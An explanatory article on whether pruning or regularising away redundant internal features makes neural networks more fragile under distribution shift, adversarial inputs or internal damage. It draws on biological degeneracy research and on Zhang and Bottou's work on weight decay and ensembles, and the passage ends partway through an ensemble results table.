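# Does removing redundant internal features make neural networks more fragile?

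## What redundancy, degeneracy and robustness mean

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network often has several internal parts that do the same job, and an engineer can delete some of them with almost no effect on how the network handles inputs that resemble the training examples.

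Engineers remove redundant features to save memory and energy. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, do it because a network with fewer active parts is easier to understand and perhaps easier to check for dangerous behaviour. It is much less clear how much the removal hurts performance when inputs start to look different, someone tampers with them, or part of the network breaks. Biologists ask a similar question about cells and organisms, and some of the vocabulary comes from them.

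### Features and representations

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in one of its middle layers that responds to cars. The unit gets its input from simpler detectors in earlier layers, and its weights favour windows in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheels in the lower part. The unit's output is a feature, which is a quantity the network computes from its input and uses in later computation. The wheel and window signals are also features.

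A feature doesn't always have its own unit. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the car signal is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. They call this arrangement superposition. The car feature in that layer is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of several units' outputs. A layer's representation is the whole set of features available at that layer.

Researchers use "feature" for several things, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a pattern of activity as a feature of a concept only if it predicts the concept and changing it changes the related behaviour. A unit that activates for cars but influences nothing downstream fails this causal test, and deleting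 it does no harm under any conditions. A count of features may also be incomplete, according to the survey. Researchers have found a single direction that makes a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but other structures that carry refusal may remain unidentified.

### Copies and stand-ins

A network has redundancy when several components carry the same information or do the same job, so that removing one changes little on familiar data. An exact copy is the purest case. *Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010), a theoretical paper on robustness in biology and other complex systems, uses "pure redundancy" only for components with identical functions in every context, and "degeneracy" for structurally different components that do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the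 example of a boat with sails and oars, which has degeneracy, whereas a twin-engine boat has redundancy.

Suppose a network has two identical wheel detectors and one window detector, and any of them is enough to identify a car. If a hardware fault disables one wheel detector, the other fully replaces it. But if long grass hides the car's wheels, both wheel detectors fail together because they are identical, while the window detector still works. Whitacre and Bender write more generally that redundancy protects against "more of the same" variations, such as the loss of a part or a rise in demand for what it supplies. The window detector also has other uses, such as detecting buses and houses, and this second half of the definition distinguishes degeneracy from a backup that is only built differently.

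*Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness* (Dey and Marchetti, 2025), written for communication networks, turns part of this idea into a count. For a given function, the degeneracy score is the number of pairs of elements that can both perform it acceptably and whose structures differ by more than a threshold δ. Counting each pair once, the three car detectors score 2, because each wheel detector pairs with the window detector but the two wheel detectors, being copies, do not pair with each other. Deleting a wheel detector lowers the score to 1, while deleting the window detector lowers it to 0, although the network is the same size in both cases. The score leaves out Whitacre and Bender's requirement that the elements also differ in what else they do. It also depends on the choice of δ and of a way to measure structural difference, and neither choice is obvious for units in a neural network.

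On familiar photographs, the two kinds of overlap look alike because any one of the three detectors seems dispensable. Real networks probably contain both. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work in which wide networks formed groups of nearly identical neurons. *Shannon observables* (2025) followed a classifier of handwritten digits through training and found that the digit's identity became readable from more and more individual neurons, and depended less on any one of them. Two neurons can both indicate a 7 while responding to different strokes, so this result doesn't establish how much of the overlap is copying.

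In the study of loss landscapes (how a network's error varies with its weights), "degeneracy" instead means directions in which the weights can move with little or no effect on what the network computes. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense.

### Three threats

Robustness, in Whitacre and Bender's general sense, is a system's ability to keep working when its surroundings or internal state change. For neural networks, these changes fall into three groups, which *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) also distinguishes.

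The first is distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same source as the training set is called in-distribution, and all other data is called out-of-distribution. Researchers create synthetic shifts by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to existing test images. Natural shifts come from new, unaltered photographs, such as pictures of the same kinds of object taken in ordinary homes.

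An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that the network makes a mistake. The attacker must keep the change within a size limit, usually written ε, and often uses the network's gradients to find the most damaging change allowed. The usual defence, adversarial training, adds such inputs to the training data.

The third threat is internal damage, such as failed memory cells that leave weights stuck at zero. Researchers also cause damage deliberately through ablation, which means switching off or overwriting an internal component to see what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to the lesion studies of neuroscience. The replacement value can be zero, the component's average output, its normal output plus noise, or its output on an unrelated input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, took its replacement values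 from the component's outputs on 15 other prompts. The choice of replacement value can affect the result, because later layers may almost never receive a zero in normal operation.

Making a network robust to one of these threats mostly doesn't make it robust to the others. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. After allowing for ordinary accuracy, they compared robustness to synthetic changes with robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard ImageNet test set. The correlation was weak for image corruptions (0.24) and close to zero for adversarial attacks (−0.05).

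Protection against one threat can even add to another. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out a mechanism in a linear model with two kinds of feature. Core features determine the answer, as wheels do for cars. Spurious features merely accompany it in the training data, like the road underneath. If the predictor has weights θ and an ordinary error of size σ, an attacker with budget ε raises its expected loss to

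c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where c₁ is about 0.80, c₂ is about 0.36, and ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. With no attacker (ε = 0) this reduces to σ², the ordinary squared error. How to compute ‖θ‖ depends on how the budget works. If the budget limits the ordinary straight-line length of the change, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

If wheels and road always appear together and with equal strength, a predictor that puts weight 1 on wheels makes the same predictions on the training data as one that puts 0.5 on wheels and 0.5 on road. But ‖θ‖ is 1 for the first and only 0.71 for the second, so the attacker does less harm to the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the second predictor, which loses half its signal when the car stands on grass. (If the budget instead limits the largest change to any one feature, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values,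 which is 1 for both predictors, and the advantage disappears unless the spurious feature has the larger scale.) Moayeri and colleagues examined twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. An extra feature that overlaps with the others on familiar data can therefore help against an attacker but hurt when the data shift.

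The trade-off does not always hold. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that resistance to adversarial changes provably gives a network some resistance to random noise. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies conditions under which adversarial perturbations improve robustness to distribution shift.

A network's tolerance of internal damage can differ from its tolerance of altered inputs. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) observes that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults and still fail on slightly altered inputs. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small digit classifier with and without adversarial examples, then set growing fractions of its weights to zero. The adversarially trained version resisted attacks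 better but began to fail at lower fault rates, with a clear gap once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that the faults undo the extra distance adversarial training puts between the data and the network's decision boundary.

### Ways of stripping features out

Pruning sets individual weights to zero (unstructured pruning) or removes whole units, filters or layers (structured pruning). Low-rank approximation replaces a layer's weight matrix with a product of two smaller matrices that keeps only its few dominant directions. Regularization adds a penalty during training, for instance on large weights, to favor simpler solutions. Sparse coding leaves the weights unchanged and represents a layer's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary, usually with a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. Training with sparse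 weights keeps most connections at zero throughout, in the hope that people can interpret the remaining ones.

These methods do not all find the same redundancy. Matveev and colleagues trained small "student" networks of increasing width to imitate a fixed "teacher", and counted how many independent directions in the space of weights they had to keep to recover the student's performance. Once the student was as wide as the teacher, each extra unit (21 weights) added only 1.7 necessary directions, down from 10.8, but the number of weights that pruning had to keep went on growing. Much of the spare capacity evidently lay in combinations of weights, which a method that deletes one weight or unit at a time could not remove. The study tested only one-shot pruning without retraining, a weak form of the technique. Still, a network that performs poorly after pruning may have plenty of redundancy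 of another kind.

### What a fair comparison requires

A compressed network that does worse on foggy images may do worse on all images, so its drop in performance under fog needs to be compared with its drop on clear images. The compressed network also needs to be compared with a smaller network trained in the normal way, to separate the effect of removing features from the effect of being small. The numbers in this table are invented.

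| Network | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unpruned | 94% | 74% | 20 |
| Large, then pruned | 88% | 72% | 16 |
| Small, trained normally | 88% | 68% | 20 |

Pruning lowered accuracy on shifted images from 74% to 72%, but it also reduced the accuracy lost to the shift from 20 points to 16. A smaller loss does not by itself show robustness, since a classifier that guesses at random loses nothing under any shift. It also helps to compare the pruned network with the small network, which is equally accurate on familiar images. The small network gets only 68% of the shifted images right, so this comparison favours pruning. If it had scored 75%, the same pruned network would look fragile for its level of accuracy.

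Taori and colleagues put this on a firmer footing by plotting 78 ordinary classifiers and fitting a curve, β, that gives the expected shifted accuracy for any familiar accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is its distance above the curve:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the familiar test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. If the small network above lies on the curve, the pruned network has ρ = +4 points. They pair this with the plain change in shifted accuracy between a network and its modified version, −2 points in the example. (Their name for that second quantity, "relative robustness", is unfortunate, since it compares absolute accuracies.) A useful modification should come out positive on both, and real ones often don't. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7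 points, yet those with one common architecture averaged 8.5 points lower under the shift than the same architecture without the treatment.

A baseline curve from one architecture and one kind of corruption may be useless for another. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to pruned image classifiers of three architectures. Different architectures sometimes fell on different lines, and accuracy on familiar images no longer predicted accuracy on pixelated or noisy ones.

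Comparisons of internal damage also depend on what counts as an equal amount of damage. Dangarikar and Merkel broke a percentage of the weights still active after pruning, so at the same fault rate a network with 80% of its weights pruned had only a fifth as many broken weights as an unpruned one. Chance also had a large effect on the results. With 40% of weights faulty, their unpruned network averaged 70% accuracy on clean digits, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, while the version with 40% of its weights pruned averaged 94%. They concluded only that pruning made little consistent difference. Testing at a single fault rate would not have shown how accuracy declined as faults increased. Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as damage or shift grows, so showing it takes measurements at several levels of severity.

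Whether removing redundant features makes a network more fragile therefore depends on which redundant features we remove, how we remove them, and which threat the network faces. In the car example, deleting the spare wheel detector matters only if the other one breaks. Deleting the window detector matters when grass hides the wheels. If the network also has a road detector, deleting it may make the network easier to attack but more accurate on cars parked on grass.

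## What biological degeneracy protects against

In 1987 the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman defined degeneracy as the ability of structures that differ in form to do the same job with respect to a given output. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a conceptual paper on the control of movement, Paclet and Duprat (2026) point out that this definition doesn't specify what counts as a different form or the same job. No two nerve cells are identical, so almost everything in a brain counts as different in form. Two parts can also do the same job by one measure of the output and different jobs by another. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already avoided the first problem in 1999 by ignoring form and asking how much each part can influence a chosen output, alone and together with other parts.

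Edelman and Joseph Gally followed in 2001 with a review of examples from every scale of biology. For instance, cells can break down glucose through two pathways, and either can substitute for the other, although their overall effects differ. In yeast, the genes in one adhesin family normally play separate roles in development, but they can replace one another when their activity levels change. Edelman and Gally noted that engineers rarely build systems this way, and instead usually give each component one function and add identical spares. Whitacre's opinion paper *Degeneracy* (2010) made the larger claim that degeneracy explains how organisms can withstand mutations and still produce the variation that evolution needs.

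### The 1999 measures

The measures rest on mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For a group of elements A and an output O,

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, and H(A, O) is the uncertainty about the pair taken together. Mutual information has no direction. It comes out the same whether A drives O, O drives A, or something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore injected random noise into one group of elements at a time and measured the information that group then shared with the output. Whatever the output does in response must come from the elements that received the noise.

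Redundancy is the sum of what the n elements contribute one at a time, minus what the whole system X contributes, as Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, set it out:

R = Σⱼ MI(xⱼ; O) − MI(X; O)

R is zero when every element affects a different aspect of the output, because the sum then equals the total, and it is large when each element alone does most of what the whole system does.

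Degeneracy looks at groups of every size. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give it as

D = Σₖ [ average MI(Xᵏ; O) − (k/n) × MI(X; O) ]

where Xᵏ is a group of k elements, the average runs over all groups of that size, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. The second term is a straight line. It gives the information that k elements would supply if groups contributed in proportion to their size. D adds up how far the real groups rise above that line.

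Staircase lighting is a small example. Flipping any switch toggles the lamp, whatever positions the others are in. In a circuit with four switches, coin tosses set the positions of one, two, three or all four while the rest stay fixed. The middle columns give the average information, in bits, that the randomly set switches share with the lamps.

| Wiring | One | Two | Three | Four | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
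| Four lamps, one switch each | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One lamp, four switches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two lamps, two switches each | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Two lamps, overlapping switches | 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |

In the last row, one switch controls the left lamp, one controls the right lamp, and two control both lamps. Each switch alone supplies 1 bit. Of the six possible pairs, five can set the two lamps independently and supply 2 bits. The pair of both-lamp switches can only toggle the lamps together, so it supplies 1 bit. The average over the six pairs is 11/6, or 1.83. Redundancy is 4 × 1 − 2 = 2. The straight line has values 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so degeneracy is 0.5 + 0.83 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.83.

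The last two rows have the same number of switches, the same lamps and the same redundancy, but they differ in degeneracy and in how well they survive damage. With two switches per lamp, two of the six possible pairs of jammed switches leave a lamp that nobody can control. With overlapping switches, only one of the six pairs makes it impossible to set the lamps separately.

The score is still imprecise because it also counts pure copies. Four switches on one lamp, for example, score 1.5. Paclet and Duprat describe a fully redundant system as having low degeneracy, but its score is low only compared with what a mixed system of the same size could reach. By the same arithmetic, a hundred switches on one lamp score 49.5, while a hundred overlapping switches on fifty lamps could score up to 1,250. Paclet and Duprat also warn that R is redundancy minus synergy, the information that appears only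 when several elements act together, so R may be zero even when a system has a good deal of both.

The degeneracy measure is harder to apply to large networks. Albert and colleagues observe that a network of 100 nodes has more than 10³⁰ groups to average over, and that the resulting number does not identify which elements are redundant. Kocaoglu and Alexander tried the measure on simulated networks of ten on-off genes. At first, cutting connections raised the score, because isolated genes never changed state and the measure could not distinguish a stable output from an inactive one. The scores fell with damage, as they should, only after the researchers made every gene occasionally flip at random. Some individual networks also scored below zero at particular group sizes, which has no clear biological meaning. Kocaoglu and Alexander concluded that the calculation is infeasible even for moderately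 sized networks. A layer in a modern language model has thousands of units, so for artificial networks the 1999 formulas are useful mainly as definitions.

### Passing spare capacity along a chain

The switches show how overlap can protect particular outputs. Whitacre and Bender propose that overlap can also let spare capacity for one job support an unrelated job, which they call networked buffering. This requires parts that can each do more than one job and that share only some of those jobs with their neighbours.

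A café with four jobs (cooking, serving, running the till and cleaning) and four staff shows the idea. In one version of the café, each person has two skills and shares one with each of two colleagues:

- cooking and serving
- serving and the till
- the till and cleaning
- cleaning and cooking

Then the kitchen goes quiet and the till needs a second person. Nobody can both cook and run the till, but the cook can take over serving, which frees the server to work the till. This moves capacity from cooking to the till in two steps, through serving.

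The café could instead have two people who can cook and serve, and two who can run the till and clean. Each job still has two people who can do it. But when the kitchen goes quiet, the second pair has to fill three places, and the idle person from the first pair can't help because they can't run the till or clean.

Whitacre and Bender compared these two arrangements in a simulation of genes and proteins. Each gene makes one protein, and each protein has two regions that bind to target molecules. A protein's behaviour is the time it spends on each target, the organism's traits are the sum of those behaviours, and the model penalizes idle proteins. Proteins with overlapping functions were exact duplicates in one kind of system and overlapped in only one function in the other. In their earlier work with this model, the partly overlapping systems coped better with changes in the available targets,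 especially large ones. They also survived more combinations of gene deletions, and this advantage increased with system size. Whitacre adds that the duplicated systems tolerated mutations but could reach few new forms through them, whereas the partly overlapping systems did well at both tolerating mutations and reaching new forms.

These results come from a model whose rules favour the mechanism. The contributions of proteins simply add up, there are few restrictions on which functions one protein can combine, and proteins automatically move to unfilled work. The mechanism also requires spare capacity somewhere in the system, since a chain of reassignments can only move a surplus that already exists. For real cells, Whitacre and Bender cite an estimate that more than half of the tolerance of genetic mutations comes from distributed responses rather than duplicate genes. Whitacre acknowledges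 that it is unknown how much of that is due to degeneracy.

### Duplicate genes in yeast

Duplicate genes are the closest thing in biology to deliberate spares, and researchers can test them directly in yeast. Deleting one gene of a duplicated pair often does a yeast cell little harm. This could be because the other copy compensates for the loss, or because neither gene matters much. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by deleting both genes. If the double deletion does much more damage than expected from the single deletions, each gene was backing up the other.

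Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, applied this test to 494 pairs, using a large set of double-deletion results. An ancient duplication of the whole genome had produced 266 of the pairs, and smaller duplications the other 228. They found backup in 39.5% of the whole-genome pairs and 18.4% of the small-scale pairs, compared with about 7% of randomly chosen gene pairs. Duplicates also interacted roughly five to six times as strongly as random pairs did. So the protection is real, but most duplicates don't show it. (The assay may miss weak compensation, which would make these figures too low.)

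Earlier studies had found little similarity between duplicate genes that back each other up, which some biologists had begun to call "backup without redundancy". Li and colleagues suspected that those studies had compared the genes too broadly. They scored each pair by the most similar functions in the two genes' catalogue entries, ignoring functions the genes do not share. This score alone predicted which pairs had backup with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding measures of how far the genes' sequences and activity had diverged raised the AUC only to 0.74. Two genes can therefore back each other up in one function while differing in others, which is close to Whitacre and Bender's definition of degeneracy.

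Backup also weakens with time. Li and colleagues estimated the age of the small-scale pairs by counting DNA changes that leave the protein unaltered. Among the ten younger pairs with backup, the older pairs had weaker backup (a correlation of 0.85, though ten pairs is a small sample). By their counts, just under a third of the younger pairs still had backup, compared with about a sixth of the ancient ones. This fits a long-standing prediction from population genetics. While one copy works, mutations in the other do the organism little harm, so they accumulate until that copy is lost or does something else. Li and colleagues think natural selection maintained the overlap in the ancient pairs that kept it.

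Duplication can even make a cell more fragile. In 2017 Diss and colleagues found pairs of duplicated yeast genes whose proteins had come to depend on each other, so that losing one disrupted the interactions of the other. Two similar components with a shared history may therefore depend on each other rather than back each other up, and the only way to find out is to remove one.

### Crab circuits with the same rhythm

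Small circuits of nerve cells drive the muscles of a crab's stomach in steady rhythms. One of them, the pyloric circuit, became a standard case for studying how different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about twenty million versions of it, varying seven connection strengths and the properties of three classes of nerve cell. They checked each version against fifteen criteria taken from biological recordings. About 2% met every criterion, and their connection strengths ranged over two orders of magnitude.

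Paclet and Duprat argue that this result established only half of what degeneracy requires. The simulation ran each circuit under one set of conditions, so it could not show whether circuits with the same rhythm would also respond alike to a disturbance. Work on living crabs has tested this. The parameters of the pyloric circuit differ two- to sixfold between animals, while the rhythm stays nearly the same. At extreme temperatures or acidities, the circuits break down in different ways in different animals, and these differences can't be detected from the normal rhythm.

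The variation here is between crabs. Each animal has one set of parameters, and a crab whose circuit fails in the heat can't switch to the parameters of a crab whose circuit would have kept working. A varied population may be more likely to include survivors, but that doesn't help the individual. These results support the point that two systems can perform equally well under normal conditions and have very different limits. They aren't evidence that spare parts inside a circuit protect it, or that removing parts would make it fragile.

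A second crab circuit, the gastric mill, comes closer to showing alternatives within one system. Powell and colleagues (2021) started its rhythm either by stimulating a particular nerve cell or by applying a peptide, a small signalling molecule. The two rhythms were comparable, although different cells and mechanisms produced them. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently. The researchers added and removed an electrical current artificially and showed that the hormone acted on the same current in the same cell both times, so the difference had to come from how the circuits worked. A sensory signal, by contrast, affected both rhythms in much the same way. Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a disturbance, much as solubility is a relation between a substance and a solvent. However, Powell and colleagues started each rhythm separately,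 so their experiment does not establish that one mechanism would take over if the other failed.

Whether a loss is detected depends on which output is measured, as well as which disturbance is applied. For years doctors believed that cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, had no effect on behaviour, until researchers tested each half separately and found clear deficits. Paclet and Duprat give a smaller example from a simulated spinal circuit with 12 nerve cells and 30 connections, which moves an elbow. Without feedback from the tendons, the elbow can still move smoothly over a reduced range, but the circuit no longer produces the three-part burst of muscle activity typical of fast movements.

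### How far the analogy reaches

The difference between identical copies and different parts that can do the same job does not depend on biology, so it applies to trained networks as much as to genes. The yeast results also suggest that backups can't be relied on to last, because a process that gains nothing from a backup is unlikely to preserve it.

The analogy with biology is weakest on selection. Organisms face heat, hunger, infection, injury and mutation, and lineages that cannot cope tend to disappear. A trait that helps under those conditions can therefore spread even if it has no benefit on an ordinary day. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on one distribution of data, with every unit working. It favors a second way of recognizing cars only if that improves accuracy on the training photographs, so any protection against fog or failed memory cells is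 a by-product. Engineers can make training more like natural selection by adding noise, altered images or artificial faults, but only for the disturbances they thought to include.

Even evolution preserves backup unevenly, as the yeast duplicates show. Some of the overlap in Li and colleagues' data was young and had not yet had time to erode, so we can't assume that living things are full of overlapping parts because overlap protects them.

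Networked buffering also applies poorly to trained networks. In the café, people notice unfilled work and move to it. In Whitacre and Bender's model, proteins similarly bind to whatever targets are available. A unit in a trained network has fixed weights and keeps computing the same function of its inputs even when another unit fails. A window detector can help the network recognise a car with hidden wheels only if later layers already use its signal. Language models do sometimes compensate for ablated components, but through responses that training has already built into their weights. Living tissue can also change its parts. Paclet and Duprat note that two groups of muscle fibres may be interchangeable during a single movement but no longer so after weeks of training or immobility have changed their composition. A deployed network changes in this way only if someone retrains it.

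In another respect, artificial networks resemble organisms more than machines. Whitacre attributes the lack of degeneracy in engineered systems to planning, because designers give each component a single job and remove overlaps to keep cause and effect easy to follow. Nobody assigns jobs to the units of a neural network. Training produces units with several uses and spreads some features across many units, as Olah and colleagues saw with the car signal among the dog detectors. Trained networks therefore have the raw material for degeneracy, and interpretability methods designed to find one readable function per part are attempts to restore the transparency that designers prefer. The biology cannot settle whether this removes any protection, because that depends on the particular network.

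Separately trained networks are a closer counterpart to the crab results, since they may agree on familiar data but differ on new inputs. According to Paclet and Duprat, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure degeneracy across trained networks by how much the networks' responses to out-of-distribution inputs vary. But pruning removes parts from one network, and differences between networks don't directly show how much that network can spare.

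Biology's most useful contribution to that question is probably its standard of proof. Paclet and Duprat require three things before calling a system degenerate: several ways of producing the same behaviour, knowledge of how each one works inside, and tests in conditions they were not selected for. Biologists seldom get all three from one preparation. Researchers who study artificial networks can read every weight, switch off any unit and restore it exactly, then repeat the test on as many altered inputs as they like. A pruning experiment that reports only accuracy on the usual test set does not meet the third requirement, so it cannot show whether the deleted features duplicated the remaining ones or were different features that could substitute for them.

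## Why training discards redundant features, and how ensembles and dropout keep them

Ordinary training can leave redundant features out of a network before anyone prunes it. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that this happens because training minimizes error on a single data distribution, and that losing these features reduces accuracy when the data change. They start by defining exactly when one set of features adds nothing to another.

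### Equivalent information

The definition uses linear probing. A researcher freezes the features at some layer and trains only a final linear classifier, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the features. Let C\*_P(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that such a classifier can reach with representation Φ on data from a distribution P. Extra features can never raise this number, because the classifier can give them zero weight. A representation Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if adding it lowers the loss:

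C\*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C\*_P(Φ₂)

The two carry equivalent information if joining them is no better than using either one alone:

C\*_P(Φ₁) = C\*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C\*_P(Φ₂)

Zhang and Bottou count only the information that a weighted sum can use, which is a narrower measure than the mutual information in the 1999 degeneracy measures. The pixels of a photograph contain everything that any feature could extract from them, but a weighted sum of pixels is a poor car detector.

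Suppose two training runs both reach the lowest loss that any representation allows on P. Joining their features cannot go below that minimum, so the two representations carry equivalent information, however different the features are. Averaging the outputs of the two networks doesn't help either, since with a convex loss any mixture of two optimal classifiers is also optimal. (Real networks stop short of the minimum, so averaging several of them still improves accuracy a little on familiar data.)

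All of this holds only for P. If the network is later used on data from a different distribution Q, a feature that added nothing on P may be the only one that still works.

### Two cues for one answer

Suppose a network has to estimate a quantity y, with mean 0 and variance 1, from two cues, x₁ and x₂, that both equal y on the training data. Its estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The squared error on the training data is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so a model that uses only cue 1 (weights 1 and 0) fits the data as well as one that averages the two cues (weights ½ and ½).

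The errors differ once a cue turns into noise with variance 1 that has nothing to do with y.

| Situation | Cue 1 only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 0 |
| Cue 1 fails | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cue 2 fails | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both fail independently | 2 | 1.5 |

When cue 1 fails, the first model outputs pure noise, and its error is the variance of y plus the variance of the noise. The second model misses half of y and adds half of the noise, so its error is ¼ + ¼. The second model does worse than the first when cue 2 fails, so averaging is a good policy only if nobody knows in advance which cue will last. If each cue is equally likely to fail, the expected error is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. With ten equally weighted cues, the failure of one gives an error of just 0.02. But if the same noise replaces both cues, as when grass hides the wheels from two identical wheel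 detectors, both models have an error of 2.

A network can also compute a cue without using it. If the final weights on cues 1 and 2 are 1 and 0 and cue 1 fails, the error is 2 whether or not the network still computes cue 2. Refitting the final weights on new data reduces the error to 0 if cue 2 is available, but only to 1 if it isn't, because the best remaining option is to ignore the noise and always output the average. Zhang and Bottou's definition and most of their experiments concern this refitted error.

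Training tends not to build the second cue. The slope of the expected error with respect to w₂ is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), which is zero once cue 1 carries the whole estimate, so cue 2 stops gaining weight. Researchers call this gradient starvation. It wouldn't happen with two ready-made cues of equal strength, because their weights would grow together from zero and end up equal. But a deep network has to learn to construct each cue from pixels through many layers, and learning the easier one removes the error that would have driven the construction of the other. According to *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024), a feature survives only if it lowers the training error below what all the other features already achieve.

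### Two opposite effects of weight decay

Weight decay, the most common form of regularization, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When the cues are ready-made, it favors redundancy, because the penalty w₁² + w₂² is 1 for the model that uses one cue and 0.5 for the model that averages both.

In a deep network, the same penalty can favor a single cue. Suppose each cue reaches the output through its own chain of L weights, which multiply together, and the penalty covers every weight in the chain. For a chain whose product is w, the penalty is smallest when all the weights are equal, which gives L × w^(2/L). The table gives the total penalty for an estimate in which the chains' products add up to 1.

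| Weights in each chain | One cue does everything | Two cues do half each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |

With three weights in each chain, keeping a second cue adds more to the weight-decay penalty than it removes. Separate chains are a simplification, because features in real networks share many of their weights. Still, the result matches the general finding, which Zhang and Bottou cite, that weight decay on inner layers encourages sparse representations.

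Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), measured a related effect in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. A weight matrix acts along a set of separate directions, each with its own strength. During training, the strongest directions grew fastest, and the effective number of directions fell in nearly every matrix. Stronger weight decay reduced it further. When Yunis deleted the weaker half of the directions from every matrix except the last, without retraining, the loss on familiar data stayed close to that of the full network. Moderate weight decay could also improve performance on held-out data. These results give little reason for concern when the test data come from the training distribution.

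*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* adds that too much of such simplification can reduce accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 41.4% in a network with an intermediate level of redundancy. A network with much less redundancy reached 39.6%, although its validation loss was almost the same.

Zhang and Bottou tested how weight decay affects a network when the task changes. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, with and without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 categories. Then they froze its features and trained a linear classifier on them using CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

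Weight decay reduced transfer accuracy much less in the opposite direction. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.4% to 76.8% and lowered transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.9% to 75.9%. A network that separates a hundred categories probably needs many of the features that ten other categories need, so weight decay discards fewer of them.

Linear probing on new labels tests only one kind of shift, and it doesn't distinguish redundant features from irrelevant ones. CIFAR-100 has several kinds of tree but CIFAR-10 has none, so a feature that separates oaks from maples is irrelevant on CIFAR-10, and losing it isn't a loss of redundancy in the usual sense. The definition of equivalent information doesn't separate the two cases, because neither kind of feature adds anything on P. A network that has lost its tree features may still recognize a truck in fog as well as before.

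### Joining separately trained networks

An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging. Zhang and Bottou instead joined the features of several networks into one list and trained a single linear classifier on all of them. The networks differed only in their random seed. If each run had found the same features, joining them would not have helped.

They trained copies of a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and probed the features on three other datasets, including iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

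| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 | 90.6 |
| Four, trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 |
| Four, trained separately and then joined | 94 million | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 93.1 |
| Ten, trained separately and then joined | 235 million | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 | 93.8 |
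| One with layers four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 | 92.1 |

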